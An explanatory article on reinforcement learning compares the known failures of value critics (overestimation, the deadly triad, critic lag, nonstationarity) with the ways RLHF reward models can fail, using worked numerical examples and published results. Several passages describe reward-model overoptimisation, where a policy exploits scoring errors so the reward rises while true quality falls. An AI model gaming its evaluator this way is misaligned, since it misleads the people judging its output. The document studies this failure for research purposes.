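# Which failures of reinforcement-learning critics reappear in reward models

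## Actors, critics and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. At each step, the policy receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment then produces a numerical reward and a new state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. In a video game, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the score. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, each action is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the text so far.

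Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow a state or an action. Developers of chat assistants also train a reward model, which scores whole responses and stands in for human judgement. Training pushes the policy towards outputs that these networks rate highly, but both networks make errors. Researchers have studied the failures of critics for decades, including value overestimation, the deadly triad, critic lag and nonstationarity. Whether a reward model can fail in the same ways depends largely on where each network gets its training targets.

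### The actor-critic loop

REINFORCE, the simplest way to train a policy, needs no critic. It runs an episode to the end, adds up the rewards to get the return, and makes the actions taken more probable in proportion to that return. The update is correct on average but very noisy, because a single return depends on many chance events. An actor-critic method replaces part of the sampled return with a prediction. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function, which can take two forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state.

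Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard loop, which runs as follows.

1. The actor picks action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s'.
2. The critic's prediction for the next state supplies a target, y = r + γV(s'). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
3. The critic moves its estimate V(s) towards y. The gap δ = y − V(s) is positive when the step went better than the critic had predicted.
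4. The actor makes action a more probable if δ is positive and less probable if δ is negative.

Other methods depend much more on the critic. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions, the actor outputs a single action, the critic scores it with Q(s, a), and gradient ascent updates the actor to raise that score. The actor learns about sampled rewards only through the critic, so the critic's errors also affect what it learns.

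### Temporal-difference targets

A critic has to learn from something, and nobody can hand it the true expected return. One option is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that actually followed, which is the Monte Carlo method. The other is to take one real reward and let the critic fill in the rest:

r + γQ(s', a')

Here a' is the action the policy takes in the next state. This is a temporal-difference target. Training an estimate towards a target that contains the model's own estimates is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapped targets are less noisy than Monte Carlo targets and are available before the episode ends, but errors in the critic's estimates carry over into them.

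Murphy gives an example with three squares in a row and a goal at the end. Only the step into the goal earns a reward, which is 1; γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. In the first episode, only the last square's estimate changes, to 1. In the second, the middle square's estimate rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third, the first square's rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each update uses information from only one step ahead, yet the goal's value spreads back to the first square. An error would spread the same way. If the last square's estimate had wrongly been 2, the estimates for the middle and first squares would have become 1.8 and 1.62.

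Practitioners can also mix the two kinds of target using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the target uses one real reward and then the critic's estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the full Monte Carlo return, without bootstrapping.

Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them and off-policy when something else did, such as an older version of the policy. SARSA, which uses the target r + γQ(s', a'), is on-policy because a' is the action the current policy actually takes. Q-learning replaces Q(s', a') with the highest estimate over all possible next actions, so it can learn from off-policy data, storing past experience in a replay buffer and reusing each piece many times. This considerably reduces the new data it needs, but the critic then trains on situations that the current policy may no longer visit.

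### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In all of this the reward comes from the environment, but no environment rewards a good summary or a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3.

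It has three steps. First, people write example responses, and supervised training on these gives a starting policy. Second, people compare responses. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model learns to predict which response in each pair the contractor preferred. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score.

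The second step rests on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it assigns each item a hidden strength p and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

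A reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the response the labellers chose relative to the score of the other.

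The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted them to make the human-written examples average 0. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so even a reward model that fitted their labels perfectly would have learned some preferences that depend on which labeller judged which comparison.

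In the third step the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the updates, an algorithm that stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the change exceeds a set limit. The score also carries a deduction. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, writes the full reward as

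R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength. The average of the log term over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. With β = 0.05, a response that has become ten times more probable than it was at the start costs about 0.12 points of reward. The paper gives two reasons for this penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. The second reason already concedes that the reward model is less reliable elsewhere.

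### PPO's value network, and methods without one

A response may be hundreds of tokens long, but the reward model scores it only once, at the end. PPO needs an advantage for every token, so it uses another learned network, the value network, which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the remaining reward under the current policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this setup, in which the reward model's score goes on the last token and each token has its own KL penalty.

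PPO-style RLHF thus uses two learned evaluators, the reward model and the value network. Lambert counts four models in all, including the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. The evaluators are easy to confuse because all three RLHF projects above started the value network as a copy of the reward model. The value network then changes with every batch, while the reward model stays fixed as the policy trains.

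Critics and reward models also do different jobs. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1.0 and the value network predicted 0.7 at some token. Without bootstrapping, that token's advantage is 0.3. If the network had wrongly predicted 0.2, the advantage would have been 0.8, but the same error would have applied to every token the policy might have chosen at that point. Lambert shows that a baseline like this, which depends on the state but not the action, affects the noise in the policy update but not its expected value. Errors in the value network bias the policy update when PPO also uses predictions at later tokens in place of the observed reward, and λ controls how far it does so.

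Group-based methods drop the value network. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so the correct answers get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, which here gives +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's value as its advantage. GRPO still needs a reward model or a rule-based checker, so errors in the reward remain even though there is no critic to add its own.

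Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. They did so to save memory, simplify training and avoid unreliable value estimates. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) provides direct evidence that these estimates can be unreliable. It estimated the true value of partial responses by sampling many continuations from each. These values often jumped sharply within a response, while the PPO critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat.

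Interest in critics has since revived, and Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, because its critic reduces noise. On short maths problems, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at about 1,000 responses per update but only matched the lightly bootstrapped versions. This is what one would expect if bootstrapping from an imperfect critic adds bias, since larger batches average out noise but do not remove bias.

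A second λ controls the critic's own training targets. In recent language-model work it typically equals 1, so the critic learns from complete returns and does not bootstrap from its own predictions.

### The two networks compared

The table lists DDPG's critic and PPO's value network separately because they differ on the points that matter most for comparing them with reward models.

| | Classic critic, Q(s, a) | PPO's value network, V(s) | Reward model, r(x, y) |
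|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Future reward after an action in a given state | Reward still to come after part of a response | How strongly people would prefer a complete response |
| Where its training targets come from | One observed reward plus the critic's own next estimate | Returns on fresh responses, sometimes mixed with its own estimates | Preference labels from people |
| When it is updated | Throughout training, alongside the actor | On every batch | Usually once, before policy training; sometimes again in later rounds |
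| What is maximised against it | The actor's action, by gradient ascent on Q | Nothing directly; it serves mainly as a baseline | The policy's whole response, less the KL penalty |

In the last row, the reward model is more like the DDPG critic than like the value network that trains alongside it. In both cases, the policy is trained to increase the model's score, so if the model mistakenly gives some behavior a high score, training pushes the policy toward that behavior.

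The main difference, shown in the second row, is that an ordinary reward model learns from outside labels, while a critic learns partly from its own estimates. Updating the policy or the reward model does not change which of two summaries a labeller already picked, so the reward model's errors do not affect its own targets. A critic's errors can affect its targets, but the real rewards it keeps receiving as the policy acts can correct them. A frozen reward model gets no such correction, so its mistakes last until somebody collects new labels.

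A critic takes on the role of a reward model when it is frozen and a policy is trained to maximise its value. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics was frozen, and training continued with its calibrated value as the only reward. The policy first outperformed fully supervised PPO, then lost that gain. This rise and fall looks much like what happens when a policy is trained to maximise a reward model.

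### Four failures

Value overestimation arises when a policy maximises an estimate that contains errors. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's estimates miss at random, some too high and some too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be too high, so choosing the action with the highest estimate creates an upward bias even if the errors themselves are unbiased. The obvious counterpart in RLHF is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the 2020 summarisation project, the reward model's scores ended up running opposite to human preference under strong optimisation.

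The deadly triad is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which can make value estimates diverge, in some cases towards infinity. Function approximation here means using a network in which changing the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Murphy traces the danger to the lack of a fixed objective, since the critic creates its targets from its own estimates in a loop that can reinforce itself.

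Critic lag is the error that arises when the critic still estimates the value of an earlier policy. Murphy advises making the critic learn faster than the actor, through a higher learning rate or more updates, so that it reflects the current policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a language-model critic with a mechanism meant to keep it calibrated to the current actor. A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes, because it trained on responses of a kind the policy may have stopped writing, even though a person's preference between two given responses does not depend on the policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO.

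Nonstationarity is change, during training, in a model's input data or in the target it is trained to predict. A critic's training typically involves both, because the policy visits new states as it learns and the target r + γQ(s', a') changes whenever the critic does. One common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the critic that is kept frozen between updates and supplies the estimates in the target. With a frozen reward model, the reward function stays fixed and only the responses change. Retraining the reward model on newer responses should keep it from falling as far behind the policy, but it also changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximise.

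## Overestimated values in a robot-control critic

Value overestimation has been documented the longest of the four failures. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) studied it in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm whose actor learns only by raising the critic's score. They proved that the critic tends to overestimate the value of such an actor's actions, measured the effect on simulated robots, and modified DDPG to reduce it. Researchers still use the resulting algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), to train walking robots.

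### The maximum of noisy estimates

The underlying argument is older than DDPG. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, whose target contains the highest estimate over all next actions. They supposed that the estimate for each action misses the true value Q(a) by a random error ε(a) that averages zero. The maximum of the estimates is then, on average, at least as high as the true maximum:

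E[ maxₐ (Q(a) + ε(a)) ] ≥ maxₐ Q(a)

If two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability, then each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5.

If n actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the average overestimate is 0.06. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that the errors cannot change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less trouble in games, where few moves are good, than in navigation, where many directions are about equally good.

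Under discounting, the true values of neighbouring states differ very little, so even an excess of 0.06 can put them in the wrong order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, for a 60-step path with five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, Q-learning should fail in unfavourable conditions unless ε is below about 0.0094. In their simulated navigation task, one type of network often produced values 10 or more above the correct ones, although no return could exceed 1.

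van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the source of the errors does not matter. Random rewards, an inflexible network or a moving target can all produce the bias. They also found it in DQN, a Q-learning network that plays Atari games from the screen image. In two games with extreme overestimation, DQN's scores dropped when the overestimation began. A uniform error would have done no such damage, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The harm comes from errors that differ between actions and states.

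### From a maximum to a gradient

DDPG trains its actor to follow the critic's gradient, because the forces at a robot's joints vary continuously and there is no list of actions to search for the maximum. In *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) describe the actor as approximating the search for the highest-scoring action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this approximation is enough to produce the overestimation bias.

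The proof compares two small updates of equal length that start from the same policy. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to policy A. The other follows the gradient of the true value function, which nobody has in practice, and leads to policy T. Q̂ is the critic's average estimate of the value of a policy's actions, and Q is their true average value if the old policy takes over afterwards.

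1. Q̂(A) ≥ Q̂(T). The update to A goes in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. If the step is small enough, no other step of that length raises the estimate more.
2. Q(T) ≥ Q(A). The same reasoning applies to the true value, which rises fastest towards T.
3. Q̂(T) ≥ Q(T). This is an assumption: on average, the critic does not underestimate policy T.

Put together, these give

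Q̂(A) ≥ Q̂(T) ≥ Q(T) ≥ Q(A)

and so the critic's estimate for A, the policy that training actually produces, is at least as high as A's true value. Suppose the critic is exactly right about T, at 10.5. Its own gradient leads to A, which it scores at 10.7 but which is really worth 10.3. The estimate for the new policy is then 0.4 too high, even though the critic made no error at all about T.

The result depends on small steps of equal length and on the third line. If the steps differ in length, the proof needs the stricter assumption that the critic is right on average for every policy along some stretch of the path from the old policy towards T. The inequalities also allow equality, so they establish the direction of the bias but not its size. If the critic underestimates T, the conclusion does not follow.

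### The bias on simulated robots

To see whether the bias appears in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. During training, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They estimated the true value by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaging the discounted returns. The critic's estimates were clearly higher than these returns on both robots. The returns came from the simulator, so the critic's errors could not distort this measure of the true value.

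To measure how much reducing the bias helped, they trained TD3 with each of its three modifications removed in turn. The modifications are taking the minimum of two critics, delaying policy updates, and adding a little noise to the action in the critic's target to reduce the effect of narrow spikes in the estimates. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
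|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed policy updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise on the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG, with none of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Removing the minimum reduced the return by 80% on Ant and by 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d, but did not reduce it on HalfCheetah. The best HalfCheetah score in the experiment, 10,307, came from a variant that, on Hopper and Walker2d, had overestimated values about as badly as DDPG. The modifications also interact. Adding only the minimum to the retuned DDPG raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

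These results are good but indirect evidence that overestimation hurt performance on three of the four robots. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also steers the policy towards states where those estimates vary less, which may explain some of the gain.

### How errors accumulate

The proof covers one small update, and the bias from a single update may be tiny. It can grow large because the critic learns from its own estimates. Training never fits every target exactly, so each estimate keeps some residual error δ, the target minus the estimate:

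Q(s, a) = r + γE[Q(s', a')] − δ

The estimate for the next state has a residual of its own, and so does the one after that. Substituting repeatedly gives

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ (rₜ − δₜ) + γ(rₜ₊₁ − δₜ₊₁) + γ²(rₜ₊₂ − δₜ₊₂) + … ]

The critic's output is therefore the expected return minus the discounted sum of all the errors that lie ahead.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 0.1 above its target (δ = −0.1). The estimate for the last step of an episode is then 0.1 too high. One step earlier, the error is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199, and one step before that, 0.297. In a long episode, the error at the early steps approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 1. At γ = 0 the critic predicts only the immediate reward, so its target contains none of its own estimates and the error stays at 0.1.

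Maximisation biases the errors in this sum upwards, so they cancel less than errors of random sign would. The bias arises because the target uses the critic's estimate for the action the actor would choose next, and training has pushed the actor towards actions with high estimates. Overrating an action therefore raises the critic's targets and makes the actor more likely to choose that action.

Fujimoto and colleagues separated the two halves of this loop in an experiment on Hopper, training critics with and without a slow target network (a lagging copy of the critic). When they held the policy fixed, the estimates settled at similar values in every case, though they fluctuated more without the target network. When the policy kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged unless the target network moved slowly. In this task, then, bootstrapping alone did not produce runaway values,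 which appeared only when the policy was also learning to maximise the estimates.

### Taking the minimum of two critics

Van Hasselt (2010) introduced the usual remedy for Q-learning in *Double Q-learning*. He linked the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. His method keeps two sets of estimates, trained on different experience. One set selects the next action, and the other supplies that action's value. In the example with estimates of 9 or 11, this gives 10 on average. When the actions are not equally good, the result can be too low, because the selected action is sometimes not the best one.

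For DQN, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used the existing target network as the second set. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this barely helped an actor-critic method, because the policy changes so slowly that the current critic and its lagging copy give nearly the same estimates. Two separately trained critics worked better, but they still shared a replay buffer and appeared in each other's targets, so their errors were not independent. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two estimates, a method called clipped double Q-learning:

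y = r + γ min( Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a') )

If the two critics value the next action at 12 and 10, the reward is 1, and γ = 0.99, the method uses the lower estimate and gets a target of 10.9. The higher estimate would have given 12.9. The method can underestimate values, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered this a lesser problem than overestimation. The policy avoids underrated actions, so errors in their values are less likely to spread through later targets.

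Later measurements confirm that TD3 underestimates values. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared TD3's estimates with simulated returns every 100,000 steps. The estimates were too low except early in training, and on some tasks the gap kept growing.

Whether clipped double Q-learning is worth using depends on how large the critic's errors are without it. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 agent designs on 14 tasks. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for the purpose. In agents that already had such stabilisers, adding clipped double Q-learning or a similar correction often made performance worse. Results on humanoid robots fit this pattern. Seo, Sferrazza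 and colleagues (2025) found in *FastTD3* that, without layer normalisation, taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), they reported that averaging worked better with layer normalisation.

Dorka and colleagues adjust the amount of pessimism during training instead of fixing it in advance. Their method compares the critic's estimates with the returns from recent episodes, then lowers future targets if the estimates were too high and raises them if they were too low.

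### Slow targets and a slower actor

Target networks address accumulation. After an update, TD3 moves the target network's parameters θ' a small fraction of the way towards the critic's parameters θ:

θ' ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ', with τ = 0.005

If the critic stopped changing, the target network would need about 138 such updates to close half the gap between them. An error in the critic therefore reaches its targets gradually, and later training has time to correct it. For Q-learning with linear function approximation, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that a sufficiently slow target network makes the estimates converge under certain conditions on the problem.

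The drawback is that the targets are always somewhat out of date. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) studied DQN, which copies its current network into a target network at intervals, on four small Atari-style games. Between copies, the current network was almost always closer to the next target network than the existing target network was. They then had DQN train preferentially on experiences where the two networks' targets agreed. Across ten full Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38%, which suggests that stale targets had been slowing learning considerably.

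Delayed policy updates are the classic way to deal with critic lag. An actor that keeps changing can exploit the critic's errors before the critic corrects them. TD3 updates its critics at every step but its policy only at every second step, an approach supported by convergence theory in simpler settings. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but they kept it at two steps because they trained the critics only once per time step, and a longer delay would have left the actor with too few updates.

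The evidence for any particular delay is mixed. In the ablation, removing it reduced the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant but slightly raised the other two scores. *Estimating Reaction Barriers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied a TD3-style agent to a chemistry problem and found that performance improved as the delay rose to 2, 4 and 8 but worsened at 16, and that the agent failed to learn at 32. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three simulated robot tasks on which TD3 did better with no delay.

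A fixed schedule of critic updates may work poorly, since the time a critic needs to catch up with the actor varies. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) found that adapting the number of critic updates during training was more reliable than fixing it in advance. With one common type of policy, performance collapsed most severely when the actor and the critic both had high learning rates.

### Which steps need bootstrapping

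An error of 0.1 can grow to 10 only because the critic bootstraps, meaning that each estimate is used in the target for the step before it. An ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices rather than on its own estimates, so in this respect it resembles the critic at γ = 0. Its errors can still be large, but they do not accumulate from one target to the next.

Maximising an imperfect estimate is enough to produce the initial bias. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver demonstrated this with ten actions that had equal true values in every state. For each action, they fitted a separate curve to exact true values at a limited set of states, without bootstrapping. The highest of the ten curves still lay above the true value almost everywhere. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a related example from outside reinforcement learning. A model can have a very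 low average error on its data and still predict arbitrarily large false gains, because an optimiser can find the small region where the model is badly wrong.

The TD3 proof also applies to reward models, because none of its three steps depends on how the critic learned. The reward model's score replaces Q̂, and the true quality of the responses replaces Q. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the comparison must use gains over the starting policy, measured on a common scale. Under the same assumptions, the gain in the reward model's score is at least as large as the gain in true quality. The KL penalty subtracts the same amount from both gains, so it does not remove this bias, but it can limit the bias by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

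Likewise, only some of the remedies carry over to reward models. Taking the minimum of two critics has a counterpart in ensembles of reward models. A target network has no counterpart if the reward model does not bootstrap, and delaying policy updates so that the evaluator can catch up makes sense only if the reward model is also being updated.

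## The deadly triad in Q-learning, and which parts of it reward models have

A critic that combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (the deadly triad) can produce estimates that grow without limit, even when there is only one action and every reward is known exactly. Unlike value overestimation, this failure does not require maximisation. An ordinary reward model uses function approximation and usually trains on responses from an older policy, so whether it can fail in this way depends on whether it also bootstraps.

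### A two-state example

The smallest example has two states, A and B, and a critic with a single weight, w. The critic estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w. A always leads to B, and no step earns any reward, so both true values are 0 and the critic is exactly right when w = 0. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) introduce the problem with this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, and credit it to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

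Suppose training updates only state A. The target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for B, which is 0 + γ2w. With learning rate α, the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

Each update multiplies w by the same factor, which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.098. If w starts at 10, the target is 19.8 and the first update raises w to 10.98. But B's estimate uses the same weight, so it rises too, from 20 to 21.96. The next target is therefore 21.74, and the gap between w and its target widens from 9.8 to 10.76. After 100 updates, w is about 115,000.

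A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it. If w starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but from any other starting value it moves further from 0 with every update. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the correct answer a "repelling equilibrium" in its own two-state version.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is 0. The update becomes w ← w + 0.1(0 − w) = 0.9w, so w shrinks towards the correct value. Training still updates only A, and each update still changes B's estimate, but B's estimate no longer affects the target.

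Without function approximation, the critic stores a separate number for each state. Updating A leaves B's estimate at 20, so the target stays at 19.8, and A's estimate climbs to that value and stops. A's estimate is still badly wrong, and remains so until training also updates B.

With on-policy data, training must also update B as often as the agent visits it. Suppose B leads back to itself 90% of the time and ends the episode 10% of the time. B's estimate is 2w, so the gradient doubles the effect of each update at B. A step from B back to B multiplies w by 0.996. The step that ends the episode has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. Every complete episode includes that final step and one update at A, which multiplies w by 1.098, so w shrinks by at least 34% per episode.

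Training can diverge even when the data are not very far off-policy. In this example, an agent visits B ten times on average for each visit to A. If training instead draws the two states equally often, w grows by about 5% on average for each pair of updates.

### Why the sampling of states matters

Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. Its usual textbook form has seven states and eight weights. Every reward is 0, and many settings of the weights give the correct value of 0 in every state. Training updates all seven states equally often, while the policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh. The weights grow without limit at any positive learning rate. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, Baird's critic is linear, so the instability does not require a neural network.

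Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, explained what the sampling contributes. They proved that, under standard technical conditions, a linear critic converges if its training states come from the process's own trajectories. Their argument has two steps:

1. Take two different sets of value estimates and compute the bootstrapped targets from each. The targets are closer together than the estimates were, by a factor of γ or less, provided that each state counts in proportion to how often the process visits it.
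2. Fit the linear critic to each set of targets. Under the same weighting of states, fitting cannot move the two sets further apart.

Repeating both steps therefore brings any starting estimates to the same answer. If training samples the states in other proportions, the fit minimises a differently weighted error and can push the estimates apart by more than discounting pulls them together. A shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states the converse, that for every sampling distribution other than the process's own, one-step bootstrapping diverges for some process and some linear critic.

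A critic that converges can still be inaccurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the critic could achieve, where a higher λ means less bootstrapping. At γ = 0.99, this multiple is 100 for λ = 0, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for λ = 1. The guarantee also covers only linear critics. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges even on on-policy data, although they considered it contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could also diverge.

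The case of λ = 1 is directly relevant to reward models. The targets are then complete returns, and each update is a step of gradient descent on a fixed error, so training converges even when it samples states in the wrong proportions. The critic then fits the states it was trained on as well as it can, but it may fit other states poorly.

### Deep Q-networks on Atari games

DQN, the Q-learning network for Atari games, combines all three ingredients and still learned to play many games well. To find out how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They varied each ingredient by degrees:

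- **Bootstrapping:** the target used 1, 3 or 10 real rewards before the critic's estimate.
- **Function approximation:** the network came in four sizes.
- **Off-policy data:** the replay buffer supplied past experience either uniformly or with a preference for steps on which the critic had made large errors. A stronger preference moves the data further from what the policy would encounter.

They also compared four ways of computing the target: plain Q-learning, target Q-learning, double Q-learning, and "inverse double" Q-learning. Target Q-learning takes the highest estimate from a target network. Inverse double Q-learning chooses the action with the target network and takes that action's value from the network in training.

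The experiments clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. A run counted as "soft divergence" if the magnitude of any estimate exceeded 100. This test is lenient because achievable values in most games are far lower, so an estimate of 90 could already be badly wrong.

No run produced unbounded estimates, but unrealistic ones were common. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. The table shows how that rate changed with each ingredient, averaged over the other settings.

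| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 real rewards in the target | Fell from 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| From small to larger networks | Rose from 53% to 67% | Stayed at about 10% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Rose from 52% to 77% | Rose from 2% to 23% |

The effect of network size contradicted what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that a larger network could keep its estimates for different states more separate, as a table does.

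Target Q-learning and double Q-learning, which both take their values from a target network, were the most stable variants. Inverse double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation but takes its values from the network being trained, exceeded the limit in 33% of runs. Reducing overestimation therefore helped, and so did bootstrapping from a separate network. In the two-state example, however, a target network does not prevent divergence. After each update of the target network, w can approach 1.98 times its value at that update, so it can keep growing.

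Many estimates rose above a million and later fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if the critic has one more learnable parameter, u, so that its estimates are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates first shoot up and then return to 0. Small counterexamples can therefore make the failure look more permanent than it is.

Runs with unrealistic value estimates usually scored worse at the games, but the settings that varied between runs also affect learning in other ways, so the estimates may not have caused the lower scores. Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, probably because the ranking of actions was still roughly right. The best combination of settings used plain Q-learning with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay.

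### Checking the RLHF pipeline

A reward model uses function approximation, so an update on one response shifts its scores for others. Training it on an earlier policy's responses creates a sampling problem similar to the one in off-policy learning. The training is not strictly off-policy, because that term means learning the value of one policy from another policy's data, which a reward model does not do.

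Reward model training doesn't involve bootstrapping, because the labels come from outside the model. They usually record preferences between responses or, for reasoning tasks, whether a solution is correct, as *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes.

A reward model with one weight makes the difference concrete. Suppose it gives response X a score of 2w and response Y a score of w, so that a higher score for X also means a higher score for Y, as with states B and A. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers X is σ(2w − w) = σ(w). If 75% of labellers prefer X, the average update on the Bradley-Terry loss is

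w ← w + α(0.75 − σ(w))

The target stays at 0.75 however w changes. At w = 10 the model predicts a preference of almost 100%, and with α = 0.1 the update lowers w by 0.025. At w = 0 it predicts 50%, and the update raises w by 0.025. From either side, w settles at ln 3, or about 1.10, where the prediction is 75%.

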